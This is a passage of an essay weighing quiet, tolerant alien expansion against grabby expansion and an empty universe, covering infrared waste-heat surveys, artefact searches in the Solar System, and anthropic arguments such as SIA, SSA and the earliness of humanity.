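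Readers of *Hidden universal expansion* raise other doubts. One argues that a civilization that wants to colonize space should already be expanding as fast as it can, so a warning might not change what it does. Another suggests that the expander could simply destroy young civilizations with fast self-replicating probes. Armstrong replies that civilizations further along might see the destruction, and that launching such probes discreetly may be difficult and take many resources. A third reader thinks expanders are more likely to hide after they have surrounded a place, because at the frontier they are racing one another for empty space.

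### Hanson's own quiet aliens

Hanson has also considered whether aliens might be common and travel everywhere, but enforce rules against visibly changing their galaxies. The blog post *UFOs*, where Hanson discusses this, argues that alien visits are a reasonable idea but doesn't claim that they happen. Still, this scenario seems to Hanson too much like a conspiracy theory.

Hanson prefers an explanation that requires fewer civilizations to hide. In his scenario, life might have begun on a distant planet, an event that happens perhaps once per million galaxies. Billions of years later, an impact knocked loose a rock carrying simple life, which drifted into the cluster where the Sun was forming among thousands of other stars. More rocks spread life between their planets before the stars drifted apart. One of those planets then produced a civilization millions of years before Earth did, and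 its members came here to watch.

To explain why our galaxy still looks untouched, Hanson supposes that this civilization forbids mass expansion and the dismantling of planets and stars, and that a strong central government enforces the ban. The civilization might have adopted the ban out of environmental values, to make regulation easier, or to protect the power of those in charge. It would also want humans to adopt the rule voluntarily. The government might stop its representatives from talking to us, in case we persuaded them to "go grabby".

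Hanson has put the chance of each of three steps at 10% or more, given the steps before it: Earth received life in this way, a sibling star produced a long-lived civilization first, and that civilization banned expansion and came here to extend the ban. The chance that all three happened is then at least one in a thousand. These figures are personal judgements, but they make the chance of a coordinated quiet civilization far from negligible.

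The reader of *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* who proposed an early quiet civilization points out that this fits poorly with the grabby aliens model. If aliens can keep all their parts quiet over large distances and prevent others from expanding, they needn't share our origin. The reader asks why Hanson takes quiet siblings seriously but doesn't mention quiet travellers from further away.

A shared origin would explain why these aliens are nearby even though life is very rare, and a ban on expansion might be easier to coordinate within one galaxy. A message can cross our galaxy's disk in about 100,000 years, but might take hundreds of millions of years to cross a grabby civilization's territory. Even a ban that covers one galaxy has to stop every ship from leaving, though, because a single escape could start a grabby civilization. Hanson's scenario therefore relies on long-lasting coordination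 across great distances, which the 2021 paper treats as difficult.

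## What evidence could tell quiet expansion from an empty universe?

Quiet expanders and an empty universe would both leave the sky looking natural. Astronomers can still try to tell them apart by searching for waste heat or alien hardware, and philosophers have asked which one our existence makes more likely.

### Waste heat from galaxies and stars

Any civilization that uses energy must eventually release it as heat. One running on starlight would absorb visible light and give off infrared, so its galaxy would look too dim in visible light and too bright in infrared. Astronomers call any swarm of collectors around a star a Dyson sphere, even if it doesn't form a solid shell.

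Early searches could rule out only extreme cases. In 2015 Griffith and colleagues checked about 100,000 objects detected by the infrared telescope WISE. Dusty galaxies also glow in the infrared, so the search could exclude only civilizations that used more than roughly 50 to 80% of their galaxy's light. A year later Lacki looked for galaxies wrapped entirely in very cold screens and found none among about three million.

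Olivia Curtis and colleagues report a more sensitive search in the fifth paper of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, published in August 2026. They modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies, using 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. To test their sensitivity, they added simulated waste heat to the data and tried to recover it. In half of the elliptical galaxies, which contain little dust, they could detect a civilization using 4 to 5% of the starlight. In half of the spirals, a civilization would have to use about 20% to be detected.

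Waste heat wasn't needed to explain the observations of any of the 129 real galaxies. The typical upper limit on waste heat is 0.3% of the starlight for 29 dust-poor galaxies without a dominant active black hole, but 50 to 70% for galaxies with dust-shrouded active black holes. The sample is also small. Curtis and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies host a civilization using a quarter of the starlight, and fewer than about 15% host one using a twentieth.

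Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) carried out a larger and cruder survey of 19,617 galaxies in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*. They treated all the mid-infrared light from each galaxy as possible waste heat, which gives an upper limit on the waste heat a civilization there could produce. They conclude that at most one in 6,200 nearby galaxies converts starlight equal to 21% or more of the Milky Way's output into heat at around room temperature. Curtis and colleagues object that the survey left out galaxies whose colours suggest active black holes or bursts of star formation, because a heavily engineered galaxy could have similar colours. Huang and colleagues had tested this and found that their limits barely changed when they included those galaxies.

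These results are evidence against expanders that already occupy our neighbourhood and use a large share of its starlight. They are much weaker evidence against expanders further away. Half of the galaxies in the larger survey lie within roughly 280 million light-years, while in the grabby aliens model civilizations originate about 800 million light-years apart if they expand at half the speed of light. The model therefore also predicts that most of these galaxies are untouched.

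Sparse probes could easily pass the same tests. The tightest typical limit is 0.3% of a galaxy's light, which for the Milky Way, about as bright as 30 billion Suns, is 90 million Suns. An expander with a billion sites in such a galaxy could use 9% of the Sun's output at each site, over a trillion times what humanity uses today, and stay within that limit.

Searches of individual stars have also found no confirmed signs of alien technology. Project Hephaistos started with about five million stars within 300 parsecs (1,000 light-years), only about 0.005% of the stars in the Milky Way. It picked out seven red dwarfs with unexplained infrared light and later added three more. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that distant dusty galaxies are common enough for chance alignments to explain all seven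 original candidates. After follow-up observations of four candidates, the project's third paper, *Project Hephaistos* (2026), names background galaxies as the leading explanation for all ten.

### Artefacts in the Solar System

Probes that give off almost no heat might still be found in the Solar System. A telescope observes a distant star at one moment, but equipment that a visitor left on the Moon could have survived for billions of years. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) counts this as a major advantage of looking for artefacts, since the search covers the Solar System's whole 4.5-billion-year history. In that time, a civilization travelling at a tenth of lightspeed could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times, according to Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) in *The Search for Technosignatures*.

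Few people have looked. The table gives the level of detail in existing maps, as Vidal and colleagues list it.

| Place | Smallest detail visible |
|---|---|
| The Moon | 0.5 m |
| Mars | 1 m for 1% of the surface, 100 m for the whole planet |
| Mercury | 250 m |
| Ceres, the best-mapped case in the asteroid belt | 410 m |
| Venus | 1 km |
| Saturn's moons | about 3 km |
| Uranus's moons | about 10 km |

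The lunar images clearly show the Apollo landing sites, and computer programs have picked out the Apollo 15 site in early trials, but nobody has searched the whole set systematically. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) cites the view that if probes are only 1 to 10 metres across, it is unsurprising that we have found none. The 10 kg probes in Ivliev's scenario of quiet expansion by AI could be even smaller, and one might fit inside a single pixel of the lunar images.

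One disputed lead is a photograph that Palomar Observatory took in April 1950, seven years before the first satellite. Villarroel and colleagues found nine points of light on it that were missing from a photograph taken half an hour earlier. They later argued that such flashes might be sunlight reflecting off objects in orbit. Other astronomers suspect flaws in the photographic plates, and Watters and colleagues challenged the supporting statistics in 2026.

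Researchers have also proposed sifting lunar soil for microscopic debris from alien technology. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) suggests that searching a cubic metre of soil might begin to set limits on how many technological civilizations the Galaxy has had. But grains that small can drift between stars by themselves, so finding one would show that a technological civilization had existed, not that it had expanded.

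### What do missing probes tell us?

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev argues that the absence of probes counts against old expanders nearby, whether loud or quiet. If even one civilization had become able to expand automatically with few resources, early enough and close enough, it should have left something in the Solar System or around neighbouring stars. Ivliev gives four possible reasons why we have found nothing: no such civilization arose within reach, expanders spread much more thinly than expected, their probes are too hard to detect, or every civilization chooses not to send any. Ivliev prefers the first, which needs no agreement between civilizations.

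Finding no probe is evidence that none is here, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good the searches have been. Let d be the chance that we would have found a probe by now if one were here. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that one is here by 1 − d. If someone initially put the probability of a local probe at 10%, they should lower it only to 9.9% if d is 1%, but to about 1% if d is 90%. Vidal and colleagues reject the classic argument that missing probes show we are alone, arguing that systematic searching has barely begun. Ivliev accepts that quiet expansion is hard to distinguish from no expansion, and says a careful search of places where objects can survive for a long time would be a more direct test.

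If such a search found nothing, small, dormant probes that nobody tried to conceal would be less likely. But we would learn little about expanders that were determined to hide and far more capable than we are, since d might stay near zero however hard we looked.

In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, Kipping and Lewis (2024) give a reason to take a crowded universe seriously before we look at the evidence. Technology spreads to nearly every available place if it appears much faster than it dies out, and to almost none if it dies out much faster. A half-full universe requires the two rates to be closely matched, so we should expect one of the extremes. They rule out the crowded extreme because we see no sign of anyone and because, for most of its history, Earth had no technology or even complex life. Expanders that kept a few hidden probes in each system and left living planets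 alone would escape both objections. Kipping and Lewis call this kind of arrangement highly contrived, because one culture would have to hold together across a galaxy despite slow communication.

### Would quiet expanders leave more observers like us?

Defenders of quiet expansion also cite our existence as evidence. If expanders tolerate newcomers, civilizations like ours can arise inside their territory as well as outside it, so there should be more such civilizations than if expanders shut newcomers out.

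The conclusion depends on how we reason about our own place in the universe. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers are in our situation, so it favours a universe with a higher proportion of tolerant expanders. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells us to reason as if we were a random member of a chosen group of actual observers, called a reference class. SSA doesn't favour a hypothesis just because it has more observers, but it does affect where we should expect to find ourselves. Suppose loud, suppressive expanders hold 40% of the universe, quiet, tolerant ones hold another 40%, and the remaining 20% is unoccupied. Civilizations like ours can arise only in the quiet and unoccupied parts, and two-thirds of them would be in quiet territory.

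The argument's defenders advise caution because philosophers disagree about whether this kind of reasoning works at all, and because the argument compares only two simple pictures of expansion. We can't use it to judge how plausible quiet expansion is in itself.

They also give no figure for how much our existence should move us, but we can estimate one. Suppose first that only civilizations sharing our date count, and that they arise equally often in both pictures. The grabby aliens model leaves roughly half of space open today, so tolerance about doubles the number of places where we could have appeared. Someone who started with a 10% belief in tolerant quiet expanders and 90% in grabby ones would move to

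(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9) ≈ 18%

A hundredfold gain would raise the same 10% to about 92%, but a gain that large would require civilizations to arise more often or the count to include later observers.

A formula in Kipping's 2026 paper, which models suppressive expansion whether or not anyone could see it, shows how much more often they would have to arise. Kipping assumes that civilizations like ours appear in proportion to λ, the rate at which expansions start. The number of such civilizations existing today is then proportional to

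λe^(−kλ)

where k depends on how fast expansion spreads and how long it has been going on. A higher rate produces more civilizations but leaves less room for them. The number peaks when expanders have filled 63% of the universe, so SIA favours a universe that is partly full. If expanders are tolerant, the second factor disappears and the number keeps growing with λ. To get a hundred times as many civilizations as at Kipping's peak, the rate would have to be about 37 times higher.

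By itself, SIA favours a universe as crowded as possible. Kipping points out that this clashes with the silence we observe, so anyone who accepts SIA needs something that limits the number of observers. Tolerant expanders wouldn't limit that number, but they could explain the silence if they also kept newcomers from becoming visible.

Defenders of quiet expansion add that SIA favours it by orders of magnitude over a universe in which civilizations are too rare ever to meet. But most of that advantage comes from civilizations being common. If they were just as common but could not travel between stars, there would be as many observers like us and no expanders. SIA can therefore favour a crowded universe over an empty one without showing whether anyone has expanded.

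Under SSA, counting later observers makes tolerant expanders less likely. If civilizations keep arising for trillions of years, almost all of them appear long after us, so a random member of the group would be very unlikely to find itself here this early. Suppose one civilization in ten has appeared by our date if expanders are grabby, but only one in a thousand if they are tolerant. The odds of tolerant expanders then fall a hundredfold, and a 10% probability drops to about 0.1%. Our existence can therefore raise the same starting probability to 92% or lower it to almost zero, depending on which observers we count and how common civilizations are.

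### Are humans really early?

Defenders of quiet expansion have two possible explanations for why humans seem to have appeared so early. Expanders might later close their regions to newcomers, which would restore a deadline for civilizations to appear if they did it soon enough. Or humans might not be early.

We arrived late compared with the stars that have formed so far. Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that 86% of the stars ever born in our Galaxy are older than the Sun. We look early only compared with the future, and how early depends on the disputed premises about small stars and hard steps.

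Kipping doubts the hard-steps account. The 2026 paper cites a challenge to it by Mills and colleagues (2025), and a video that Hanson quotes in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* gives an alternative, in which the aging Sun changes Earth's environment and forces living things to adapt. If intelligence is an advantage, it might then be close to inevitable after a few billion years. Kipping also thinks that red dwarfs, the smallest and most numerous stars, never give rise to creatures like us, which would explain why we find ourselves around a larger star at this date.

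Hanson replies that hard steps would explain why intelligence took about half of the Sun's life to appear, whereas this timing would be a coincidence if intelligence only had to wait for the Sun to reach the right state. He agrees that planets of small stars face more obstacles and finds it modestly surprising that the Sun is as big as it is, but he again points to ocean worlds as a likely exception.

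Hanson's larger objection is that Kipping's view implies a huge number of intelligent species among the roughly 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe. Since we see none of them, he argues, a species like ours must have only a tiny chance of ever becoming visible from afar, which he considers very bad news for our future. A reader of the post replies that most intelligent life might develop in ways that aren't visible from a distance. Quiet expansion is one such way, so it fits Kipping's view better than Hanson's.

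The outcome of this dispute largely determines how strongly humanity's earliness counts against tolerant expanders. If no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humans are among roughly the first 11% of civilizations to appear, even with six hard steps and no deadline. That is close to the one in ten assumed above for the grabby picture, so the hundredfold penalty would almost vanish. But the grabby aliens model would also lose much of its support, because it would have little earliness left to explain.

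### The earliness argument in reverse

Some philosophers object that the same reasoning can count against the grabby aliens model. If grabby civilizations fill the universe and last for a very long time, most observers who ever live will belong to one. A random observer should then expect to belong to one and to live much later than we do. On this view, our living early and outside a grabby civilization is evidence that such civilizations never become common.

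The original argument avoids this only if we set aside some of what we know. We have to assume enough astronomy to work out when and where civilizations arise, pretend not to know our own date, and take it as given that we don't belong to a grabby civilization. It is hard to say how likely grabby civilizations should seem to someone with such an odd mix of knowledge and ignorance. Critics compare this reasoning to the doomsday argument, which infers that humanity will probably die out soon because otherwise we would be unusually early among all the humans who ever live.

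Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, argues that Hanson's explanation replaces one puzzle with another. Hanson uses the deadline set by grabby civilizations to explain why we are not among the many observers that red dwarfs could produce. But if grabby civilizations themselves contain vast numbers of observers, we would probably be among those instead.

The natural reply is to compare ourselves only with civilizations that arise independently on planets. Barta answers that if we can exclude grabby observers because we know we aren't grabby, we can also exclude observers around red dwarfs because we know our star isn't one. That would remove the puzzle the model was meant to solve. Hanson's choice to count only independent civilizations isn't arbitrary, since the model is about when civilizations begin, but there is no agreed rule for deciding whether this is the right comparison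 group.

Another way to avoid this problem is to suppose that expanders contain few or no observers. They might be automated machines, or AIs that are intelligent but not conscious. Barta finds this unappealing because even very slow reproduction would produce enormous populations across so much space.

That objection is weaker against sparse quiet probes, which don't need a population. If they also prevent new civilizations from arising, there are few later observers and our position is unsurprising. If they tolerate newcomers for trillions of years, civilizations can still arise around red dwarfs, and we are early again. Our position would be just as unsurprising in an empty universe where small stars produce no observers.
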